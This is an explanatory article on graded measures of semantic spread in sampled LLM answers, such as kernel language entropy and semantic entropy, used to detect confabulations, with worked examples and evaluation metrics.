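# Graded measures of semantic spread in sampled answers: kernel, embedding and nearest-neighbor methods

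## From groups of identical meaning to graded similarity

Graded measures of semantic spread estimate how uncertain a large language model is about a question by asking it several times and comparing the answers. The model is more likely to be right when the answers agree in meaning than when they differ. Semantic entropy, the best-known measure of this spread, sorts the answers into groups of identical meaning and depends only on how probable each group is. Graded measures instead score the similarity of every pair of answers, so two answers can count as partly alike. Developers can use either kind of measure to decide when a system should decline to answer, look something up, or hand the question to a person.

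A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulations" for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a medical question about the target of the drug Sotorasib, to which a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (incorrect). Either answer reads fluently on its own, so repeated sampling is needed to reveal the inconsistency.

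Refining these measures does not help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A model that learned a common misconception in training may repeat it on every run, leaving no spread to measure. There is also no spread if the user sets the temperature, the parameter that controls how random the draws are, to zero.

### Entropy over strings and entropy over meanings

The oldest way to score the spread is the entropy of the strings themselves:

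$$H(x) = -\sum_{\mathbf{s}} p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)\,\ln p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)$ is the probability of the whole answer $\mathbf{s}$, which is the product of its token probabilities. The entropy is zero when a single string has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. But it counts paraphrases as different outcomes. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33.

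Semantic entropy makes this merger systematic. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that labels one text as entailing, contradicting or neutral to another, makes the call. For groups $C_1,\dots,C_M$, the version that Farquhar and colleagues use is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} P(C_k)\,\ln P(C_k)$$

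where $P(C_k)$ adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in group $k$, rescaled so that all the groups sum to one. This is a white-box measure, since it needs the model's token probabilities. Many commercial models return only text, and for those Farquhar and colleagues offer a black-box variant, discrete semantic entropy, which puts the share of samples in each group in place of the probability:

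$$\mathrm{DSE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{|C_k|}{n}\,\ln \frac{|C_k|}{n}$$

with $n$ the number of sampled answers. In their experiments the two forms perform about equally well.

### What a hard partition discards

Both forms of semantic entropy sort answers into groups with the same meaning and ignore how close the groups are to each other. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an entropy computed on a graph of answers, points out that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as from "house". It gives the example of two models that each produce ten answers, which fall into three groups of the same sizes and probabilities. One model's groups are unrelated and the other's are close in meaning, but semantic entropy is the same for both.

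Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that the partition also ignores the spread within a group. A group of five identically worded answers counts the same as a group of five that barely passed the entailment test.

Sameness of meaning does not always have a clear boundary, so even a good NLI model cannot always find one, and differences in similarity within and between its groups are not always noise. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, give the example of the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", where the responses "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. They also note that an NLI model's judgments are not guaranteed to be transitive. The model may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. The usual grouping procedure compares each new answer with only one member of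 each existing group, so in such a case the groups can depend on the order in which the answers arrive.

Farquhar and colleagues themselves report a failure of this kind. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1 October 1998" on some runs and just "1998" on others. The procedure put the full dates and the bare years in separate groups, so semantic entropy flagged a confabulation even though the answers did not conflict.

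The loss is easiest to see at the extreme. Suppose that all $n$ answers land in separate groups. Each group then has a share of $1/n$, and

$$\mathrm{DSE} = -\,n\cdot\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{n} = \ln n$$

whatever the answers are. Ten samples per question is the usual number, as *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) notes, so the measure sticks at $\ln 10 = 2.30$. Ten slightly different descriptions of the same event get that score, and so do ten unrelated inventions. The white-box form escapes the constant, but at a price: when every group holds a single answer, it goes back to being an entropy over strings, which was the thing it was supposed to replace.

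The ceiling matters little when ten separate groups are rare, as they probably are with one-word answers. But Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of groups rises steeply with answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The newer models they tested also wrote longer answers, averaging 4.1 words for Llama 3.1 and 4.9 for Phi-3-mini, against 2.3 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Even these answers are very short. The ceiling is a much more serious problem for summaries and translations, which run to full sentences.

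Discrete semantic entropy is also coarse below its maximum. Four answers allow only five combinations of group sizes, so the entropy can only be 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 or 1.39. Ten answers allow at most 42 values. Many questions therefore get the same score, which does not help decide which of two answers to trust. A small sample can also miss meanings that the model would produce on further runs, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) finds that the discrete form underestimates the true semantic entropy. Graded similarity does not by itself fix this separate problem.

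### A four-answer example

In an example small enough to compare the measures by hand, a model answers the question "When was the bridge opened?" four times.

- Near case: "1931", "in 1931", "the early 1930s", "the early thirties".
- Far case: "1931", "in 1931", "1874", "in 1874".

In the near case, "1931" entails "the early 1930s" but is not entailed by it, so a strict two-way test puts them in different groups. In the far case, the dates contradict each other, so they also form two groups. Each case has two groups of two, so discrete semantic entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ in both, even though the near answers could all be true at once and at least two of the far answers must be false.

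Now let the similarity be 1 within a group and $s$ between groups. With the answers in the order above, the table of all pairwise similarities, the similarity matrix, is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & s & s\\ 1 & 1 & s & s\\ s & s & 1 & 1\\ s & s & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with $s = 0.8$ in the near case and $s = 0$ in the far case. Fixing the similarity within groups at 1 leaves out the spread inside a group, so any difference between the two scores comes from the distance between groups alone.

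These values of $s$ are assumed, and a real similarity function may not separate near answers from far ones as well. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) took correct answers, rewrote each so that only the key fact changed, and compared the two versions with a general-purpose sentence encoder. The average similarity was 0.91. Such a function might well give "1931" and "1874" a high similarity, and the far case would then look like the near one.

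### From a matrix to a number

Nearly all the measures, hard or graded, follow a pipeline that Lin and colleagues set out in three steps:

1. Sample $n$ answers to the question.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair and fill the matrix $S$.
3. Reduce the matrix to one number.

Hoche and colleagues write this as $U = F(S)$, where one function compares pairs of answers to fill a matrix and another, $F$, aggregates the comparisons. Discrete semantic entropy also fits this scheme. Its matrix contains only zeros and ones, and its $F$ takes the entropy of the group sizes. Moving to graded similarity therefore involves two choices, how to fill the matrix and how to summarize it, and either can cause a gain or loss in an experiment.

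About the simplest graded summary is the average dissimilarity, which Lin and colleagues compute from the row sums of the matrix:

$$U_{\mathrm{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}$$

In the near case the sixteen entries add up to 14.4, so the score is $1 - 14.4/16 = 0.1$. In the far case they add up to 8, so the score is 0.5. Four identical answers would score 0, so the near case is now close to full agreement, as a human reader would judge it.

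Another of their scores is a continuous version of the number of groups. It divides each entry of the matrix by the square root of the product of its row sum and column sum, then adds up the positive eigenvalues of the result. For a matrix of zeros and ones with clean groups, the total equals the number of groups. In the example, the total is $1 + (1-s)/(1+s)$, which gives 2 meanings in the far case and 1.11 in the near case.

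Comparing every pair of ten answers with an NLI model takes 90 passes, because there are 45 pairs and the model has to process each in both directions. An encoder that turns each answer into a vector (an embedding) needs only ten passes, after which the similarities are simple arithmetic. Kuhn and colleagues thought the NLI comparisons took little computation compared with sampling, since their NLI model had 1.5 billion parameters and could process a pair faster than the main model could generate one token.

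### Scoring the question or scoring one answer

Each score so far describes a question $x$ as a whole. Lin and colleagues call such a score an uncertainty, $U(x)$, and distinguish it from a confidence, $C(x,\mathbf{s})$, which describes one particular answer $\mathbf{s}$. For a normal distribution, the variance is an uncertainty, and the negative of an observation's distance from the mean is a confidence.

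The bridge example is too symmetric to show how question-level and answer-level scores differ, so suppose instead that three runs give 1931 and one gives 1874. With similarity 0 between the two dates, the question-level score, average dissimilarity, is $1 - 10/16 = 0.375$. The answer-level score, each answer's average similarity to the whole sample (itself included), is 0.75 for the three answers that agree and 0.25 for the other. A question-level score can warn a user of a problem, but choosing among the answers requires answer-level scores. Lin and colleagues found that their answer-level scores predicted the correctness of individual answers better than question-level scores did.

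Most experiments on question-level scores avoid the issue by testing whether the score predicts the correctness of a separate answer, outside the sample. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1 to measure the spread, plus one at temperature 0.1 to stand for the model's best answer, and checked only that one against the reference. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) follows the same design.

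### Measuring whether a score works

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, say that a useful score should rank right answers ahead of wrong ones and be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. An entropy of 0.693 is not a probability, so research on semantic spread mostly tests ranking and leaves calibration for a later step. Three ranking metrics recur, and all of them can be computed from five invented questions. For each question, the last column gives the model's accuracy if it answers that question and every question with a lower uncertainty score, and refuses the rest.

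| Question | Uncertainty score | Answer | Accuracy on questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| B | 0.3 | right | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| C | 0.5 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| D | 0.7 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| E | 0.9 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 |

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Two wrong and three right answers make six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6 = 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so the coarseness of discrete semantic entropy can lower its AUROC. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over strings across 30 combinations of model and task.

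**AUARC** (area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which Farquhar and colleagues abbreviate AURAC) is the model's accuracy on the questions it still answers, averaged over all thresholds for refusing. With five questions, it is the mean of the last column, 0.80. A perfect ranking would place both wrong answers last and score 0.87, while random refusal would average 0.60.

Those two bounds depend on the model and the dataset, so a raw AUARC is hard to interpret on its own. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had a random value of 0.61 and a best possible value of 0.87 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. For OPT, an older model of the same size, the bounds were 0.09 and 0.23 on questions drawn from Google searches. An AUARC of 0.23 would therefore be the best possible result for OPT on those questions but below random for LLaMA on TriviaQA.

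**PRR** (prediction rejection ratio) corrects for this by stating how much of the distance from random to perfect the score covers:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}} = \frac{0.803 - 0.600}{0.870 - 0.600} = 0.75$$

A PRR of zero means that refusing the answers rated most uncertain works no better than refusing at random, and a negative value means that it works worse. PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation or summarization. AUROC requires each answer to be judged right or wrong, and Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, complain that researchers have chosen the cut-off rather arbitrarily, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. PRR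 figures also need to be compared with some care. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), for example, computes the ratio only up to the point where half the answers are refused, on the grounds that a system that refuses more than half of its questions is of little practical use.

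## Kernel language entropy: von Neumann entropy of a graph of answers

Nikitin and colleagues introduced kernel language entropy, which differs from semantic entropy in both steps of the pipeline. It fills the similarity matrix from a graph of entailment labels, then reduces the matrix to a number by taking the entropy of its eigenvalues. The second step is easier to follow on its own, so it comes first, using the assumed similarities from the bridge example.

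### Entropy from the eigenvalues of a matrix

An eigenvector of a similarity matrix is a list of numbers, one per answer, that the matrix only scales. The eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the bridge example, the eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) represents what all four answers share and has eigenvalue $2+2s$. The eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1) contrasts the two groups and has eigenvalue $2-2s$. Eigenvectors that contrast two answers in the same group, such as (1, −1, 0, 0), have eigenvalue zero because those answers are identical.

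Dividing the matrix by the number of answers makes the eigenvalues sum to one:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{1+s}{2},\qquad \lambda_2 = \frac{1-s}{2},\qquad \lambda_3=\lambda_4=0$$

If none of them is negative, they have the form of a probability distribution, and their Shannon entropy is the von Neumann entropy of the scaled matrix $K$:

$$\mathrm{VNE}(K) = -\mathrm{Tr}(K\ln K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

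with $0\ln 0$ counted as zero. In the near case ($s=0.8$) the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.325. In the far case ($s=0$) they are 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy is 0.693. Discrete semantic entropy was 0.693 in both.

The formula comes from quantum mechanics, where a density matrix describes a system that may be in any of several states. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and its diagonal sums to one. Two quantum states can overlap, so that no measurement fully tells them apart, and the more they overlap, the lower the entropy of their mixture. Nikitin and colleagues apply the same mathematics to sampled answers, treating them as states whose overlap is their similarity in meaning, without assuming that language models are quantum systems.

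Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of distinct answers, which is $e^{0.325}=1.38$ in the near case and $e^{0.693}=2$ in the far case. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed this count as a general measure of dataset diversity, borrowing from ecologists, who take the exponential of the entropy over species as an effective number of species. For $n$ items, it runs from 1, when all are identical, to $n$, when all are completely dissimilar. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of such measures, notes that most of those based on the overall distribution of the data can similarly be read as an effective number of items or modes.

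Lin and colleagues' average dissimilarity also separates the near case from the far one, but it rises more slowly as the answers become more scattered. For $m$ equal groups with nothing in common it is $1-1/m$, so going from five groups to ten raises it only from 0.8 to 0.9, while the effective number doubles. Friedman and Dieng consider this loss of sensitivity a weakness of using average similarity to measure diversity. How much it matters for catching errors is less clear, because a model that gives five unrelated answers is already very likely to be wrong.

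The entropy is defined only if the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, that is, if the similarity is a kernel. Entailment judgments do not guarantee this. If an NLI model matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, the matrix of zeros and ones has the eigenvalues 2.41, 1 and −0.41, and the last has no real logarithm. Nikitin and colleagues therefore build a graph from the judgments and derive a kernel from the graph.

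### From entailment labels to a kernel

The standard version of the method has six steps after sampling:

1. Run the NLI model on every pair of answers in both directions, and keep only the most probable label each time.
2. Score each label 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. Add the scores for the two directions to get the weight $W_{ij}$ of the edge between answers $i$ and $j$.
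3. Form the graph Laplacian $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the total edge weight at each answer.
4. Compute the heat kernel $e^{-tL}$, with $t = 0.3$ by default.
5. Rescale the kernel so that every diagonal entry is $1/n$.
6. Take the von Neumann entropy.

Entry $(i,j)$ of the heat kernel is the amount of heat at answer $j$ after one unit starts at answer $i$ and flows along the edges for a time $t$. Heat flows faster along heavier edges, so answers that entail each other exchange a lot of it and contradictory answers exchange none directly. *Diffusion Kernels on Graphs and Other Discrete Input Spaces* (Kondor and Lafferty, 2002) proposed such kernels as a graph counterpart of the Gaussian kernel. The heat kernel has the same eigenvectors as the Laplacian, and each Laplacian eigenvalue $\mu$ becomes $e^{-t\mu}$. These new eigenvalues are always positive, so the kernel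 is valid even when the entailment labels are inconsistent.

In the near case of the bridge example, "1931" and "in 1931" entail each other, so their edge has weight 2. "1931" entails "the early 1930s", but the reverse direction is neutral, so edges between the groups have weight $1+0.5=1.5$. In the far case, the dates contradict in both directions, so the weight is 0. The table also includes two extremes for comparison.

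| Four answers | Weight within groups | Weight between groups | Eigenvalues of $L$ | Entropy at $t=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 2 | 2 | 0, 8, 8, 8 | 0.75 |
| Near case | 2 | 1.5 | 0, 6, 7, 7 | 0.92 |
| Far case | 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 1.23 |
| All contradict | none | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.39 |

For the near case, the exponentials are $e^0 = 1$, $e^{-1.8} = 0.165$ and $e^{-2.1} = 0.122$ (twice). Dividing by their sum, 1.410, gives 0.709, 0.117, 0.087 and 0.087, which have an entropy of 0.92. The four cases are in the order a reader would want, although the near case's entropy is now much further from zero than it was with the raw similarities.

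Dividing the kernel by its trace (the sum of its diagonal) is enough in this example because all four answers have the same position in the graph. Step 5 matters when groups differ in size. Suppose that nine answers agree and a tenth contradicts them all. Heat placed on the tenth stays there, so its diagonal entry is 1, while heat placed on any of the nine spreads out and leaves only 0.115 behind. Dividing by the trace would give two leading eigenvalues of 0.49 each, as if the tenth answer counted as much as the other nine together, and an entropy of 0.81. Step 5 sets every diagonal entry to $1/n$, which gives leading eigenvalues of 0.87 and 0.10 and an entropy of 0.53.

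### Grading through diffusion

Each edge weight is the sum of two labels scored 1, 0.5 or 0, so it can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. Two unrelated answers get a weight of 1, and so does a pair for which the NLI model finds entailment in one direction and contradiction in the other. These five levels are still enough for kernel language entropy to distinguish between sets in which every answer forms its own group, whereas discrete semantic entropy gives all such sets of the same size the same maximum score. For ten answers and $t = 0.3$, the scores are as follows.

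| Relation between every pair of ten answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment both ways | 0 | 0.15 |
| Entailment one way, neutral the other | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Neutral both ways | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Contradiction both ways | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The rest of the grading comes from the diffusion, which makes the similarity of two answers depend on the other answers in the sample. For example, the edge between "1931" and "in 1931" has weight 2 in all three cases below. After rescaling so that each answer has similarity 1 with itself, the similarity of these two answers is 0.71 if all four answers agree, 0.65 in the near case and 0.54 in the far case.

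Heat also reaches answers that have no edge between them. If a model answers "1931", "1934" and "the early 1930s", the two exact years contradict each other, but both entail the third answer. At $t=0.3$, some heat flows between the two years through the third answer, giving them a similarity of 0.08. That is reasonable for measuring how concentrated the answers are, but less so for catching errors, since at least one of the years must be wrong.

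The half weight for neutral pairs is also a judgment call. Ten answers that are all neutral to each other score 1.30, slightly less than the 1.37 for ten answers split into two contradictory groups of five. A model that gives ten unrelated answers therefore looks slightly more certain than one that splits its answers evenly between two dates, if the NLI model labels unrelated answers neutral rather than contradictory.

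### Full agreement does not score zero

Four answers with exactly the same meaning score 0.75, more than half of the maximum for four answers. The heat kernel never gives two separate samples a similarity of 1 at finite $t$, because some heat always stays where it started. With $n$ agreeing answers, every edge has weight 2, the Laplacian has the eigenvalue 0 once and $2n$ for all the others, and the lowest possible score is

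$$\ln Z + 2nt\,\frac{Z-1}{Z},\qquad Z = 1+(n-1)e^{-2nt}$$

At $t = 0.3$ this floor is 0.75 for four samples, 0.68 for five, 0.15 for ten and below 0.01 for twenty. De Domenico and Biamonte (2016) derived the unweighted form of this expression in *Spectral entropies as information-theoretic tools for complex network comparison*. They defined the same kind of density matrix, the heat kernel divided by its trace, to compare networks such as those of the human microbiome. In their results too, a fully connected network has an entropy near zero only when the diffusion parameter is large, while a network of isolated nodes has the maximum entropy at any value of the parameter.

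Nikitin and colleagues list it as a useful property that a kernel with a single nonzero entry has zero entropy, and they interpret such a kernel as representing a model that gives a single answer. Under the standard recipe, however, ten copies of one answer produce a full ten-by-ten matrix and a score of 0.15.

The floor doesn't distort a ranking if every question has the same number of samples, because every question then has the same floor. It does matter when setting a fixed threshold or comparing scores from samples of different sizes. An open-source implementation, LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.kernel_language_entropy*, divides the entropy by $\ln n$ by default, so the maximum is 1 for every sample size, but the floor still falls from 0.54 with four samples to 0.07 with ten.

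### Semantic entropy as a special case

Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any grouping of the answers, some kernel has a von Neumann entropy exactly equal to the semantic entropy. The proof constructs it. Let the groups be $C_1,\dots,C_M$ with sizes $m_1,\dots,m_M$ and probabilities $P(C_k)$ that sum to one. Order the answers by group and define

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} K_1 & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & K_M\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_k = \frac{P(C_k)}{m_k}\,J_{m_k}$$

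where $J_m$ is the $m\times m$ matrix of ones and all entries outside the blocks are zero.

- The matrix $J_m$ has the eigenvalue $m$ once, for the pattern of all ones, and the eigenvalue 0 the other $m-1$ times. The block $K_k$ therefore has the eigenvalue $P(C_k)$ once and zeros otherwise.
- The eigenvalues of a block-diagonal matrix are those of its blocks taken together. For $K$ they are $P(C_1),\dots,P(C_M)$ and some zeros, so none is negative and they sum to one.
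- The von Neumann entropy is then $-\sum_k P(C_k)\ln P(C_k)$, the semantic entropy. ∎

The scaled matrix in the far case was already a kernel of this type, with two blocks filled with 1/4, so its entropy was $\ln 2$.

The theorem shows that some kernels reproduce semantic entropy. It does not guarantee that the kernel used in practice does so when the groups are clean. For example, the heat kernel at $t=0.3$ gives 1.23 in the far case, where semantic entropy is 0.693. Greater generality also does not imply that any particular kernel predicts errors better, which only experiments can show.

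A property that Friedman and Dieng prove for the Vendi score accounts for the difference. In terms of entropy, if answers from different groups have similarity zero, then

$$\mathrm{VNE}(\text{all}) = H(p_1,\dots,p_M) + \sum_k p_k\,\mathrm{VNE}(\text{group } k)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$ and $H$ is the Shannon entropy. The first term is discrete semantic entropy, and the second is the average spread within groups. In the far case the first term is 0.693, and each group of two agreeing answers contributes a floor of 0.541, weighted by one half, which together make 1.23. The block-diagonal kernel sets the second term to zero by treating all the answers in a group as identical.

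### Setting the diffusion time

The time $t$ acts as the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how far apart two answers can be and still count as similar. Changing $t$ greatly affects the four bridge cases.

| $t$ | All agree | Near case | Far case | All contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

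The score is graded only when the time is between two extremes. With a very short time, no heat moves, and any set of answers scores as complete disagreement. With a very long time, the heat spreads evenly over each connected part of the graph, and the score becomes the entropy of the sizes of those parts. If the parts happen to be the groups of identical meaning, as in the far case, this limit is exactly discrete semantic entropy. But a single neutral label gives an edge enough weight to connect two groups, so the limit usually merges more answers than semantic entropy does.

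Nikitin and colleagues offer two ways to choose $t$. The first is to try several values on questions with known answers and keep the best. The second needs no labeled data. It starts from a graph with no edges, adds edges until the graph is complete, and plots the entropy against the number of edges. When $t$ is large, the entropy drops to zero after relatively few edges, so the score would no longer distinguish moderately connected samples from fully connected ones. Users can rule out such values with these "entropy convergence plots" and pick from the rest. The default of 0.3 passes this test. Both the floor and the collapse depend on the number of answers, so a value that works for ten answers may not work for fifty.

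The alternative to the heat kernel is the Matérn kernel,

$$K = \left(\frac{2\nu}{\kappa^2}\,I + L\right)^{-\nu}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\nu$ controls smoothness and $\kappa$ is a length scale. It reduces large Laplacian eigenvalues by a power law and not exponentially, and its scaled eigenvalues approach those of the heat kernel as $\nu$ grows. With the default $\nu=\kappa=1$, the four bridge cases score 1.07, 1.13, 1.26 and 1.39. The order is the same, but the range is narrower. A narrow range does not in itself hurt AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

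### Groups as nodes, mixed kernels and cost

A variant, KLE-c, first groups the answers as semantic entropy does, then treats each group as a single node. The weight of the edge between two groups is the sum of the weights between each answer in one and each answer in the other. The matrix is smaller and easier to read, and full agreement scores exactly zero because there is only one node. In the bridge example, the near case scores 0.12 and the far case 0.693.

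KLE-c does not measure the spread within groups, and with a plain heat kernel it can also fail to reflect their sizes. Two contradictory groups have no edge between them, so they score $\ln 2$ whether the answers divide five to five or nine to one. Nikitin and colleagues also tried combining the heat kernel with one that holds the groups' probabilities, which makes the score depend on group size.

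They apply the same idea to individual answers in a mixed kernel,

$$K_{\mathrm{FULL}} = \alpha K_{\mathrm{HEAT}} + (1-\alpha)K_{\mathrm{SE}}$$

with $\alpha=0.5$ by default, where $K_{\mathrm{SE}}$ is a kernel that encodes semantic entropy. The plain heat kernel is a black-box method, while the mixed kernel also uses the model's token probabilities. It dilutes the grading, because $K_{\mathrm{SE}}$ is the same for near and far groups. If $K_{\mathrm{SE}}$ is the block-diagonal kernel of the theorem and the two groups are equally probable, the near and far cases score 0.94 and 1.05, against 0.92 and 1.23 without the mixture.

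Kernel language entropy takes about as much compute as semantic entropy, because sampling and NLI comparisons use most of the compute in both. Calculating the eigenvalues for $n$ answers adds roughly $n^3$ elementary operations, or about a thousand for ten answers, which is negligible next to one pass through a neural network.

### The original evaluation

Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on five datasets, for a total of 60 settings. The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow requests). The datasets were TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (real Google searches), BioASQ (biomedicine) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). They removed the passages that come with the questions in every dataset except SVAMP, because the passages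 would have made the tasks too easy. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so the answers were longer than the few words typical of these datasets.

The experiments followed the sampling method of Farquhar and colleagues, with ten answers per question to measure the spread and a separate one to grade. Another model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, graded this answer against the reference, and its grades matched those of human raters in 90 of 100 cases. DeBERTa-Large-MNLI supplied the entailment labels for both the graphs and the groups.

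By AUROC, the heat kernel beat semantic entropy in 72% of the settings, discrete semantic entropy in 77%, and the entropy of token probabilities in 90%. It also beat P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true, in 83%. The mixed kernel beat semantic entropy in 77% of the settings but lost to the heat kernel in 60%. By AUARC, the heat kernel beat semantic entropy in 70% of the settings and the discrete form in 93%. The parameters were tuned on 100 questions per dataset, except on SVAMP, which used the defaults. With default parameters throughout, the heat kernel still beat semantic entropy by AUROC in 68% of the settings and the mixed kernel did so in 83%, so this advantage does not depend on tuning.

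In the paper's binomial test, a win rate of at least 62% is significant at the 5% level. The test assumes the 60 settings are independent, but they reuse the same five datasets and several closely related models, so the true threshold is probably higher. A win rate also counts a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1. The AUROCs for the two largest instruction-tuned models better indicate the size of the gain.

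| Dataset | Llama 2 70B: semantic entropy | P(True) | Heat kernel | Falcon 40B: semantic entropy | P(True) | Heat kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| SVAMP | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

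The average gain over semantic entropy was 0.09 for Llama and 0.04 for Falcon, and the reported uncertainty on each figure was mostly 0.02 to 0.04. On Natural Questions with Falcon, semantic entropy was slightly ahead. For Llama, P(True) came within 0.02 of the heat kernel on every dataset except TriviaQA, so a quite different method achieved much of the same improvement over semantic entropy.

The gain depends heavily on the type of model. The heat kernel beat semantic entropy in 93% of the 30 settings with instruction-tuned models, but in only half of the 30 with base models. Nikitin and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes token probabilities less reliable, which would weaken white-box scores such as semantic entropy. In support of this, the discrete form of semantic entropy, which ignores token probabilities, beat the white-box form in 93% of the instruction-tuned settings.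 But unreliable probabilities cannot be the whole explanation, because the heat kernel also beat the discrete form in 90% of those settings. That comparison is the cleaner test of grading, since neither score uses token probabilities. With base models, the heat kernel beat the discrete form in 63% of the settings, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about one time in ten.

Nikitin and colleagues also compared versions of the method across 48 settings. All of them beat semantic entropy, including the Matérn kernel, KLE-c and several mixtures, and the plain heat kernel did best. One version made the edge weights continuous by replacing the hard labels with DeBERTa's probabilities for each label. It did worse than the heat kernel on hard labels, so continuous weights didn't help, at least with this classifier. For base models, where token probabilities seem to carry more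 information, they recommend the mixed kernel.

To see why the scores disagreed, Nikitin and colleagues looked for questions that semantic entropy and kernel language entropy ranked very differently. In one, Llama 2 70B named James Hutton every time as the geologist who introduced the principle of uniformitarianism, but it varied the details, sometimes adding his nationality, the century or a definition of the principle. The grouping procedure found only two equivalent answers, so semantic entropy was high although the model was right. Most of the answers entailed one another in at least one direction, and kernel language entropy was lower. Semantic entropy has the same fault in the BSkyB example of Farquhar and colleagues. This suggests that the advantage of kernel language entropy should grow with longer and more detailed answers, as Nikitin and colleagues expect, though their experiments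 stop at single sentences. They left kernels on embeddings and tasks such as code generation to later research.

### The same entropy on candidate tokens

Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, moved the calculation from whole answers to single tokens. Their method needs only one answer and measures whether the most probable tokens at each position contradict each other. If the most probable tokens after "$1," are "699" and "499", the uncertainty is about a price, whereas with "an" and "the" it is only about wording.

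An NLI model would be too slow to run at every position, so Dentan and colleagues use word statistics from Wikipedia. Tokens that often have the same neighbors, as "699" and "499" do, can replace each other in a sentence, and the method treats them as contradictory. The edge weight is one minus the share of frequent neighbors that two tokens have in common, except that a token and its own prefix count as fully compatible. From the graph they compute the heat kernel $\kappa$ and scale it by the token probabilities:

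$$M = \frac{\Pi^{1/2}\,\kappa\,\Pi^{1/2}}{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Pi^{1/2}\,\kappa\,\Pi^{1/2}\right)}$$

where $\Pi$ is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities. The score is the von Neumann entropy of $M$, and multiplying the scores of the tokens in a claim gives a score for the claim. The entropy is high only when the probability is spread over several tokens and those tokens contradict each other.

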